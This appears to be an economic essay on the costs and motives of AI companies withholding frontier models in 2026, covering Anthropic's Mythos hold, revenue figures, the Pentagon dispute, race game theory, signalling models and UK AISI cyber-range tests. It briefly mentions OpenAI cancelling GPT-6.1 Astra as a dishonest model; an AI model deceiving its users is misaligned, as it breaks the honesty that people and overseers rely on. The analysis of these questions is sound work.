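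Nobody outside Anthropic knows which percentage is right. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus, but a customer who switched wouldn't necessarily pay twice as much. Dianne Penn told Axios that the better model gave customers a "lower overall cost per task", presumably because it needed fewer attempts. If each task did cost less, a customer who did the same work with Fable would pay Anthropic less. Revenue would then rise only if the model attracted new customers or new kinds of work.

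Some of the extra revenue would also have gone toward the chips that serve customers. If half is left after those running costs, $0.8 billion in lost sales is $0.4 billion in lost profit. The share could easily have been smaller. Anthropic usually books computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026), so it had to order most of its capacity for April 2026 when it was a far smaller company. It had to buy anything more at short notice and at a premium. If the chips needed for a dollar of sales cost 90 cents at short notice instead of the usual 50, the same $0.8 billion in sales would earn only $80 million in profit.

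If Anthropic couldn't get more chips at a reasonable price, the loss from holding back a model depends on how much each model earns from the same chips. Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million tokens it wrote, and Fable 5 cost $50. A group of chips that writes 10 million tokens an hour with Opus would earn $250. If Fable 5 needs twice as many chips per token, the group writes 5 million tokens an hour and still earns $250, so holding it back costs nothing. If it needs one and a half times as many, the group earns $333 an hour, and holding it back loses $83, a third of what the chips earn with Opus. If it needs three times as many, the group earns $167, and Anthropic would have earned less by selling it. This last case is plausible, because the company had called Mythos "very expensive" to serve.

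The table below combines the terms for three levels of spare capacity, in millions of dollars. Only the revenue base is a real figure.

| | Plenty of spare chips | Few spare chips | No spare chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue from a general release | 800 | 160 | 0 |
| Profit lost during the hold | 400 | 80 | 0 |
| Later profit lost from departed customers | 230 | 60 | 0 |
| Value of other work with the freed chips | 0 | 30 | 0 |
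| Expected loss from accidents avoided | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Net cost of the hold** | **530** | **10** | **−100** |

If the company has plenty of spare chips, the example assumes that customers who account for 1% of revenue leave for a year. At the second-quarter rate, they would have spent about $460 million, half of it profit. The freed chips earn nothing extra because the company already had idle ones. If it has no spare chips, it immediately uses the freed ones to serve customers of the older models.

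Few customers probably left because of the hold, since no rival was selling anything as good as Mythos at the time. Rijo reported that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. Some could still have left, because enormous growth in a few customers' spending would make up for the loss. Anthropic had about 250 customers who each spent more than $10 million a year, so losing even five would have cost it at least $50 million a year.

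The $100 million for accidents comes from assuming a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss. Nobody can check that estimate, but the 19-day shutdown of Fable 5 in June is an example of what can go wrong after a release. If the model would have added 10% to revenue, the shutdown cost about $240 million in sales, almost a third as much as the whole hold. An April release with weaker safeguards might have led to a longer shutdown.

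### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

A hold that cost hundreds of millions of dollars might show up in the company's accounts. Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November, when it amended the documents for its public offering. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals Rijo gives minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from the previous quarter | Operating result | Fable 5 on sale |
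|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | | Loss of $1.7 billion | No |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million | About three days |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million | Whole quarter |

Anthropic grew three times as fast in the quarter when it withheld its best model, Mythos, from most customers as in the quarter when it sold a version to everyone. The increase in dollars was also larger, at $6.8 billion compared with $5.4 billion. These figures don't show that withholding Mythos raised sales. Demand for the older models was growing so quickly in the spring that it would have hidden a loss of 5% or 10%, and nobody knows what revenue would have been if Mythos had been on sale in April.

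The third quarter doesn't isolate the value of a release any better. If revenue had kept growing by 144%, it would have reached about $28 billion, but several things slowed growth. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that price cuts on new model versions and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. Mowshowitz pointed to customers' dislike of several Opus models, a strong rival in GPT-6 Astra, problems with how Fable stored data, and claims that people use AI less in the summer. It's also hard for any company to more than double its sales every three months once they exceed $11 billion.

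The return to an operating loss had little to do with the hold either. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. If the company had sold Mythos widely in the spring, it might have had to buy some of that expensive computing sooner.

Anthropic could make a much better estimate from its own records. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview by May, and the company could compare the change in their total spending after April with the change at similar organisations that didn't have it. The comparison would still be flawed, because Anthropic chose the participants for their role in security and not at random. Anthropic hasn't published such a comparison.

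Another way to measure the cost of a hold is an event study of the company's share price. Economists estimate how much the price would have moved on a given day if it had simply followed the market, subtract that from the actual movement, and attribute the difference to that day's news about the company. Of the three developers that delayed or restricted flagship models in 2026, only Google had a publicly traded parent company, Alphabet, at the time. But nobody appears to have published an event study of Alphabet around 30 September, when Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon.

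Such a study probably wouldn't find much. Suppose Alphabet is worth $4 trillion and its value typically moves by 1.5%, or $60 billion, in a day for reasons unrelated to the overall market. If investors expected the hold to cost $2 billion, the share price would fall by 0.05%, far too little to notice. Investors also learned from the same announcement that Google had built an unusually powerful model, which might have pushed the price up.

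Holding back a model could still cost a company's owners more on paper than the company loses in sales, if it makes growth look weaker. Mowshowitz noted that the estimate of Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the third-quarter revenue news. At May's $965 billion valuation, that would be about $39 billion. Executives preparing to sell shares may therefore worry more about a delay's effect on the next quarter's growth than about the lost sales.

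### The cost of safeguards

When a developer ends a hold by adding safeguards, it keeps paying for them as long as the model is on sale. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing for the work it covered. Suppose a model brings in $100 million in revenue a month and costs $40 million to run, and the same 20% applies to all customer use. Monitoring then costs $8 million a month and reduces profit from $60 million to $52 million, a fall of 13%. If only half of the work needs monitoring, profit falls by about 7%.

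Monitoring can end up costing more than the original delay. A month without that model on sale would cost at most $60 million, and much less if most customers kept using an older one. Eight months of full monitoring would cost $64 million. Monitoring also uses chips, so a company that is short of them serves fewer customers.

Anthropic bore a different cost when Fable 5 passed risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. In its early data, no more than 5% of sessions involved a hand-off. If those sessions were of ordinary size and Anthropic charged the lower Opus price for all of each one, it lost at most about 2.5% of Fable's revenue. The loss of profit would be smaller, since Opus is presumably cheaper to run. The greater danger is that customers who keep getting the weaker model will stop paying for the better one. Laboratories and security firms are likely to be handed to Opus far more often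 than the average customer, so the 5% average is a poor guide to how many of them left.

Objections to Fable's handling of data may have cost more, though nobody has published a figure. To look for misuse, safety staff need to keep records of customers' requests. Some businesses can't allow this because their requests contain medical records, client files or unreleased code. Mowshowitz mentioned data retention first among the reasons for Anthropic's rough third quarter, and noted that the company discussed the problem in its investor filing. Anthropic changed the data-sharing terms when it updated the model in September, which suggests it thought the old terms were losing it business.

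These losses would have been hard to predict in April. An executive can estimate the cost of a nine-week delay fairly easily, but not how many hospitals or banks will object to the terms of the next model.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War shows how a refusal with a modest direct cost can put a much larger sum at risk. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the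 consequences of a mistake, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the department used the model, so it was risking the business by refusing to permit uses it might never have detected.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. President Trump and Hegseth acted the next day, and agencies including the Treasury and NASA began removing Claude.

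Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its executives told the courts what they expected to lose. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* carried a Reuters list of their estimates:

| Business at stake | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected contracts with the department | More than $150 million a year |
| All public-sector business expected in 2026 | More than $500 million a year |
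| Expected sales through a partner that replaced Claude in a project for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million |
| Disrupted talks with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| Total effect on 2026 revenue | "Multiple billions of dollars" |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. One financial technology company also cut a $10 million contract to $5 million because of the dispute, and another customer paused a $15 million contract. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them.

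Those estimates are probably too high. Anthropic's executives were predicting losses to support a request for emergency relief, so they had every reason to describe the worst that could happen. The California court blocked the government's measures on 26 March, before most of the damage could occur, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. In Washington, where Anthropic was challenging a designation under a separate law, judges refused emergency relief on 8 April and referred to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

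The losses could still grow. In November Anthropic was still waiting to hear whether the full Washington court would rehear the case it had lost in September. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026) notes that the government's appeal in the California case was also still open in October. If the designation stands, defence contractors will have a lasting reason to choose another supplier.

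The loss Anthropic could expect on 26 February, when it knew about the threat but not about the court rulings, is the relevant measure of what it was willing to give up. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about half a per cent of revenue at the first-quarter rate. If, for example, Anthropic saw a one-in-four chance of a lasting ban that would cost it $2 billion in sales, the expected loss from the ban would be $500 million, much more than the value of the agreement.

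Anthropic may also have expected to win some customers. Claude reached the top of Apple's US ranking of free apps on 28 February, ahead of ChatGPT, according to LightSource. Free downloads bring in little money, though some users presumably became subscribers. OpenAI also gained, because it announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

### Customers under Chinese control

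In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by firms from places where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China, even if those companies were based elsewhere. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times at the time that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Amodei gave a similar figure, "several hundred million dollars", in his February 2026 public statement refusing the Pentagon's terms.

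This was a lot of money for Anthropic at the time. A loss of $300 million a year would have been about 4% of its run-rate revenue in October 2025, which was $7 billion. That is a larger share than it gave up by losing the Pentagon agreement, though in this case it faced no comparable threat of retaliation.

Both figures come from Anthropic, which didn't explain how it calculated them or say what period they covered. They are revenue figures, so they don't subtract what Anthropic saved by no longer having to buy chips to serve those customers. If it was short of chips, it could sell the same capacity to someone else. The rule was also meant partly to protect its other sales, as the company said it worried that Chinese-controlled firms would use Claude's answers to train competing models. Its other reasons concerned national security, such as laws that can force those firms to share data with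 the Chinese authorities. The net cost was probably well below several hundred million dollars, but nobody outside the company can say how far below.

### How rivals change the sum

A company's rivals are making the same calculation, and their choices affect what a hold costs it, as a simple game with two companies shows. Each has a new model ready and decides whether to hold it back for three months. If both hold, each earns $100 million from its old model. If only one releases, it earns $150 million and the other earns $60 million. If both release, each earns $120 million. These profits are before subtracting an expected accident cost of $30 million for each company that releases.

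| Profits in millions of dollars (A, B) | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 100, 100 | 60, 120 |
| **A releases** | 120, 60 | 90, 90 |

Company A earns more by releasing its model, whatever Company B does. Holding back costs A $20 million if B also holds back and $30 million if B releases. B is in the same position, so both release and each earns $90 million, although each would have earned $100 million if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

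The result would change if courts made developers pay more for the harm their models do. If the expected accident cost rose to $55 million, a company whose rival held would earn $95 million by releasing and $100 million by holding. If its rival released, it would earn $65 million by releasing and $60 million by holding. Each company would therefore hold only if it trusted the other to hold too. If the expected cost rose above $60 million, both would hold whether or not they trusted each other. An executive who cares about outsiders can produce the same effect by adding outsiders' expected losses to the company's own.

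Companies also face this choice again with each new model. Suppose each holds back until the other releases early, then releases early itself in every later round. The first company to break the arrangement earns an extra $20 million once, then loses $10 million in every later round. It gains nothing overall if it gives each round at least two thirds as much weight as the one before. But the arrangement fails if a company can't tell whether its rival is holding back, or expects to win so decisively that there won't be another round.

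*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies that last possibility. It assumes that several teams are racing to build the first extremely powerful AI and that only one can win. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing to that rival.

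When all the teams know each other's skill, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

*leader's safety level = lead over the second team ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1*

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing a level just under 0.3. It would then have almost a 30% chance of a safe victory, but it gets nothing if the leader wins. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety level to 0.2, where the second team can no longer get ahead, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

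Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't tell how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead.

Their model gives too high a cost for an ordinary commercial delay. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models, and a company that is two months late loses some sales but not the whole market. The model fits better if a company believes, as Anthropic told investors, that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Then a short hold on research could cost far more than the $0.8 billion or so in sales at stake with Mythos, while withholding a model only from customers might cost very little.

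Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make less extreme assumptions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argue that in most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products. These pressures may be too weak for AI, and competition to be first may then lead companies to spend less on safety than is good for society, or even less than they would all prefer. But the payoffs can change, so the companies aren't necessarily stuck in a prisoner's dilemma.

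Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to numbers in the game above. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain more when they all act responsibly (the $100 million), lose less when they act responsibly alone (the $60 million), gain less by taking advantage of a careful rival (the $120 million), and expect a worse result if nobody is careful (the $90 million). The fifth is trust that the others will cooperate. To encourage cooperation, they recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about an AI race, doing safety research together, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

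The two papers give different reasons to welcome or fear openness. When OpenAI published its perplexity scores, it showed rivals how far ahead or behind they were, which can make a close race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The outside evaluators that Anthropic admitted could instead tell rivals whether Anthropic was keeping its safety promises, and knowing that would make a company less afraid to hold back a model of its own.

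## Whether the motive can be read from the conduct

Outsiders can't see why executives held a model back, but they can ask whether executives who cared only about profit would have done the same. If so, the decision isn't evidence of concern for safety, however much the company talks about it. If not, the decision is what economists call a costly signal, an act that reveals a hidden trait because it wouldn't be worthwhile for anyone without that trait.

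### Spence's job applicants

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) described an employer who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they will be. He showed that education can separate good workers from poor ones even if it adds nothing to their productivity, provided that getting it is less of a burden for the good workers, counting time, effort and fees together.

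In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A given amount of education costs the more productive workers half as much as the others. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a required level, *r*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who reaches that level keeps 2 − *r*, and a more productive one keeps 2 − *r*/2. Either of them could skip education and keep 1. Only the more productive workers will get the education if

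*1 < r < 2*

If *r* is 1.5, a less productive worker who got the education would keep only 0.5, so only the more productive workers, who keep 1.25, get it. If *r* is 0.5, even the less productive workers keep 1.5, so everyone gets the education and the employer learns nothing from it. If *r* is 3, nobody gets it.

Spence added that people who get an education needn't think of themselves as signalling. Similarly, executives might hold back a model purely to protect people, and outsiders could still learn something about the executives from that decision.

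### When a hold is evidence of concern

For an AI company, let *c* be the net cost it expects from holding a model back, leaving publicity out. Let *B* be the commercial benefit of being seen to hold back, and *a* the value that a concerned company puts on the harm it avoids. An unconcerned company holds back if *B* is at least *c*. A concerned company holds back if *B* + *a* is at least *c*. Outsiders can therefore infer concern from a hold only if

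*B < c ≤ B + a*

Both companies face the same cost, but the concerned one gets something in return that the other doesn't value. This has the same effect as cheaper education in Spence's example.

Suppose holding back a model would cost a company $300 million and bring publicity worth $100 million, and a company concerned about the model's harm would value avoiding it at $250 million. An unconcerned company would lose $200 million by holding back, so it releases the model, while a concerned company would come out $50 million ahead, so it holds back. Anyone who knows these figures can therefore tell from the decision whether the company is concerned about the harm.

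Now suppose the company is so short of chips that holding back the model would cost only $80 million. Even an unconcerned company would then come out $20 million ahead by holding back, so both kinds would do it. Outsiders couldn't tell them apart by their conduct, even though the concerned company cares as much as it did before.

A release isn't proof of indifference either. If the hold cost $400 million, the concerned company in this example would release the model too.

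The three explanations of why companies hold models back correspond to different ranges of *c*:

| Net cost of the hold | Who would hold back | Sufficient explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or less | Any company, even in secret | Ordinary business reasons |
| Above zero, up to *B* | Any company that can publicise the hold | Publicity |
| Above *B*, up to *B* + *a* | Only a concerned company | Concern about harm |
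| Above *B* + *a* | Nobody | |

In practice outsiders know the figures only roughly. The nine-week hold on Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic between nothing and $1 billion. Suppose that every cost in that range is equally likely, that *B* is $200 million and that *a* is $300 million. An unconcerned company would then have held back in 20% of cases and a concerned one in 50%. An observer who had thought the two kinds of company equally likely should now put the chance that Anthropic was concerned at

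*50 ÷ (50 + 20) = 71%*

If the publicity was worth $600 million, the percentages become 60 and 90, and the answer falls to 60%. With figures like these, the restriction is modest evidence of concern, and that evidence weakens as the publicity becomes more valuable.

*B* also depends on what the public believes. In Spence's model, the employer revises its beliefs after seeing how each group of recruits performs, and customers can do the same with AI companies. If they decide that holds are stunts, *B* shrinks, fewer unconcerned companies hold models back, and the remaining holds become better evidence of concern. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how developers might show good intentions, lists such shifts in a signal's meaning as a difficulty, along with "fakeability", or how easily a company could send the signal without doing what it stands for.

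A developer gains almost nothing from a hold that nobody knows about, so any real cost it accepts is evidence of concern about safety. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, discussed Anthropic's delay of the first Claude in a report on costly signals in AI. CSET counted the delay as such a signal because Anthropic could not later win back what it lost by waiting. The public didn't hear of the delay for about a year, but Anthropic may have expected to get credit for it eventually.

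CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also describes promises that work as signals because breaking them would lose the promiser money, reputation or political support. A company could promise to withhold a model until an outside laboratory had approved its safeguards. The promise would be credible only if customers would punish the company for breaking it. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after it dropped its commitment to pause, so any harm to its reputation was evidently bearable.

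### What each explanation predicts

Nobody outside a company knows *c* and *B* precisely, so how the company holds back a model may be better evidence of its motive than the fact that it does. A company that worries about hackers should handle a dangerous model differently from one that wants attention or is waiting for chips.

| | Concern about harm | Publicity | Ordinary business reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
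| Announcement | Warns the people who need to prepare; may otherwise keep quiet | Loud, with emphasis on the model's power | Quiet, or none |
| Duration | Until safeguards work or others have had time to prepare | Short, ending before customers leave | Until chips arrive, running costs fall or engineers fix the faults |
| Price | Cheap or free for defenders | High, to exploit scarcity | High while chips are scarce, lower later |
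| Evidence | Enough to check the danger, without helping attackers | Striking stories that are hard to check | Little |
| Outside testing | Early, with power to delay the release | Welcome if it will confirm the model's power | As much as customers or governments demand |
| After a rival releases a similar model | Releases if holding back no longer prevents much harm, but keeps safeguards | Releases quickly | Releases if it has the chips |

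A rival's release is a poor test of a company's motive. It raises *c*, because customers can now go elsewhere. It lowers *a*, because criminals can use the rival's model instead, and it lowers *B*, because the company's model is no longer unique. All three explanations therefore predict that the company will probably release its own model. Its response would reveal much about its motive only if it kept holding the model back.

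The next table compares the three most prominent holds of 2026 on the same points.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Prominent, though after a leak | OpenAI confirmed a newspaper report | Prominent, as a product "rolling out soon" |
| Duration | Nine weeks until Fable 5 | Never released; successor in November | 13 days |
| Price | High, with $100 million of free use; 60% lower for Fable 5 | None | Low, and due to double after 30 November |
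| Evidence | 244-page system card | Faults described in general terms | Long safety report |
| Outside testing | A UK government body published its results | None reported | US government and other outside testers |
| Rivals' releases | Stayed restricted after OpenAI gave thousands of vetted users a security model | Stayed cancelled after Argon went on sale | On sale about two weeks after new OpenAI and Anthropic models |
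| Explanations that fit | Each of the three on some points | Business reasons or concern, but hardly publicity | Any of the three |

Google held Argon back for only 13 days, which can't have cost it much. On 30 September the company limited the model to vetted security experts, and *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala) noted that it gave no date for a general launch. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), the announcement by Google's chief AI architect, advertised a model for coding and office work that was "rolling out soon", though news reports presented the company as withholding its most powerful model over safety concerns. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could have Argon.

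Google also had reasons to hurry. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon For Developers, Businesses* (2026) described Google as trying to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays and a change of leadership at its AI laboratory. Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Fable 5's launch price. It was evidently using a low price to attract customers rather than exploiting scarcity.

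Politics may explain part of the 13 days. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive and other technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, pledging to police the risks of their own systems. Google gave the government early access to Argon and announced the restriction the next day. Washington had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June, so a short preview for officials was a small concession to protect against the same treatment.

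The restriction on Argon's hacking abilities is more lasting than the short delay. Through its Fairwind Program, Google gives vetted defenders a version without the usual limits on cyber work, and Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Google was adding hundreds of partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the aim is to give governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies a head start over attackers. Everyone else still gets the limited version. For as long as Argon is on the market, this costs Google some sales to security professionals who don't qualify, so the restriction is better evidence of concern about hackers than the delay is.

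Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was the most drastic of the three decisions, but it may be the least informative about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI got little good publicity from it, so *B* was small, but *c* may have been zero or negative, since few customers would have wanted a dishonest model. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol, another model of the same generation, within days of the cancellation (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*).

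The motive for holding back Mythos Preview is harder to read. The loud announcement fits a desire for publicity, the fall in price between April and June fits a company waiting for cheaper computing, and the free use for defenders fits concern about safety. A comparison with OpenAI doesn't settle the matter. That same month, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams after checking who they were, according to Arametis' *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026). The article gives the number of organisations with access to Mythos as 52 and describes both approaches as defensible. Mythos had done substantially better than the ordinary GPT-5.4 in Anthropic's tests, so OpenAI was probably distributing a less dangerous model, and its wider access doesn't show that Anthropic was needlessly strict.

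### Independent tests of Mythos Preview

The publicity view would be much more convincing if Anthropic had invented or greatly exaggerated the danger. The best independent evidence on this comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that had early access to Mythos. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that AISI's job was to measure the model's abilities, not to judge Anthropic's motives. AISI had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on the same tasks.

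The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In one, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack requires a long chain of steps, so AISI also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control. AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

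Mythos failed on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates industrial control systems, although it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, not the industrial part. AISI tested a newer version in May. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, and did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With only ten attempts each time, the improvement from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the new success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

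These ranges were easier than many real targets. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The systems had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Quinn, a journalist who covered the results, wrote that it was still unclear whether Mythos was the fundamental threat Anthropic had described.

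That judgment is fair for banks and power stations, but many small firms and local hospitals are weakly defended, and a criminal with such a model could attack large numbers of them at once. AISI's evidence indicates that the danger to them was real, though Anthropic's larger claims remained unproved.

AISI's tests also have little bearing on the ability Anthropic stressed most, finding unknown flaws in widely used software. The people who maintain that software provide stronger evidence. OpenBSD's developers fixed the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos had found, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Linux developers fixed a set of flaws that could have given an attacker control of a computer. These developers are unlikely to have changed their code to help Anthropic with its marketing, so the fixes suggest that the flaws were real.

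### Whether smaller models could do the same

Sceptics have also claimed that smaller, cheaper models could find some of the same flaws. If so, withholding Mythos would have protected few people, because attackers already had what they needed. Anthropic made a similar argument in June when defending Fable 5.

The claim is difficult to test fairly. A small model may recognise a flaw when shown the faulty passage of code, but Mythos had to find the passage first. Suppose a program has 10,000 passages and one contains a serious flaw. A small model that always recognises the flaw, but also flags 1% of sound passages, would report about 100 false flaws along with the real one, and an attacker or defender would have to check them all. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program and count their mistakes as well as their discoveries.

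Scores on a shared test are the next best evidence. CyberGym measures how well models find and exploit known weaknesses in real software. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos scored 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. By September, a model from Google's cheaper and faster Flash line had reached 86.2%, according to SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*.

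Google's result came about five months after Anthropic's announcement, so it doesn't show that small models could match Mythos in April. But it suggests that Anthropic's restriction could give defenders only months of extra time. Google also limited its own model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to security researchers in the Fairwind Program. As a competitor, Google would have had little reason to copy Anthropic's precaution if it had thought the danger was imaginary, although it might have wanted some of the same publicity.

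### Flaws reported and fixed through Glasswing

Project Glasswing was supposed to use those months to repair important software. When Anthropic announced the project, developers had fixed only about 1% of the serious flaws that Mythos had found in the company's tests. Mythos had found those flaws within the previous month and the participants were just starting work, so the figure isn't a fair measure of Glasswing.

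By June participants had reported finding more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. Judging how much safer the project made people would also require knowing how many of the flaws were real, how many had been fixed, and how many users had installed the fixes. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic promised in April to share Glasswing's work and lessons. Even a thorough public count might miss some repairs, since a large company can fix a flaw in its private systems without telling anyone.

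AI had made finding flaws much faster, but people still had to check each report, write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it. Anthropic gave $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software, compared with $100 million in free use of its model to find flaws. A company that had planned mainly around repairs might have given maintainers a larger share, though the free use cost Anthropic less than the list price.

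In April, Anthropic made a general release depend on better safeguards, and Fable 5 came with filters against most hacking requests. The timing of the release is consistent with Anthropic having met that condition, but also with it releasing the model because it had just obtained more chips. The date therefore doesn't show that the work on safeguards was finished.

### Accurate warnings and honest mistakes

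Even perfect tests of a model's abilities wouldn't show why a company had issued a warning. If Mythos could break into any bank in the world, Anthropic's warning would have been both accurate and superb advertising. Being accurate may even make it better advertising, since customers who check the claim will find it true. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted Anthropic's work on defence, cybersecurity and public policy as a long-term strategy to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. That interpretation could be right even if Anthropic believed every warning it gave.

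A sincere warning can also be wrong. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but its staff couldn't have known this in advance. The harm they expected when they made the decision is what matters for *a*. Suppose a company correctly sees a one-in-twenty chance of disaster in each of twenty models and holds them all back. On average, nineteen of those holds will have prevented nothing. Critics can call them needless, and the company will have no way to show the disaster it avoided.

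A real danger also doesn't always lead a company to hold back a model. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the critical level for hacking, because it thought the safeguards were good enough. Two companies that are equally worried about a model's abilities may disagree about the safeguards, so one can release it without caring less about safety.

A company's record over several years is more informative than a single decision, but only if some of the decisions were expensive. Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. AI developers release models every few months, and each hold can earn them trust that helps sell the next model. An unconcerned company might therefore accept a $50 million loss on one hold if it expected the added trust to earn it $80 million later, which is income that counts as part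 of *B*. Ten such holds would be no better evidence of concern than one, even though they would look like a long history of restraint.

The model also treats a company as if it had a single mind. Suppose five executives vote on whether to release an AI model. Two want to hold it back because they fear it will harm people, one wants to hold it back for the good publicity, and two want to sell it. The hold passes three to two. It needed both the safety votes and the publicity vote, so neither motive alone explains the company's decision. If someone who cared only about sales replaced one of the worried executives, the company would release the same AI model.

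## How trustees without equity and shareholders differ in what they stand to gain

One vote can decide whether a company releases a model, so what each voter stands to gain matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $1 trillion would earn another $5 billion from a release. The release would also carry a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would make the company worthless and cost society $20 trillion, including the owners' loss.

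The shareholders expect to lose $1 billion from the disaster (0.1% of $1 trillion), so they expect a net gain of $4 billion from the release. Society as a whole gets the same $5 billion but expects to lose $20 billion, for an expected net loss of $15 billion. This ignores any benefit to customers beyond what they pay.

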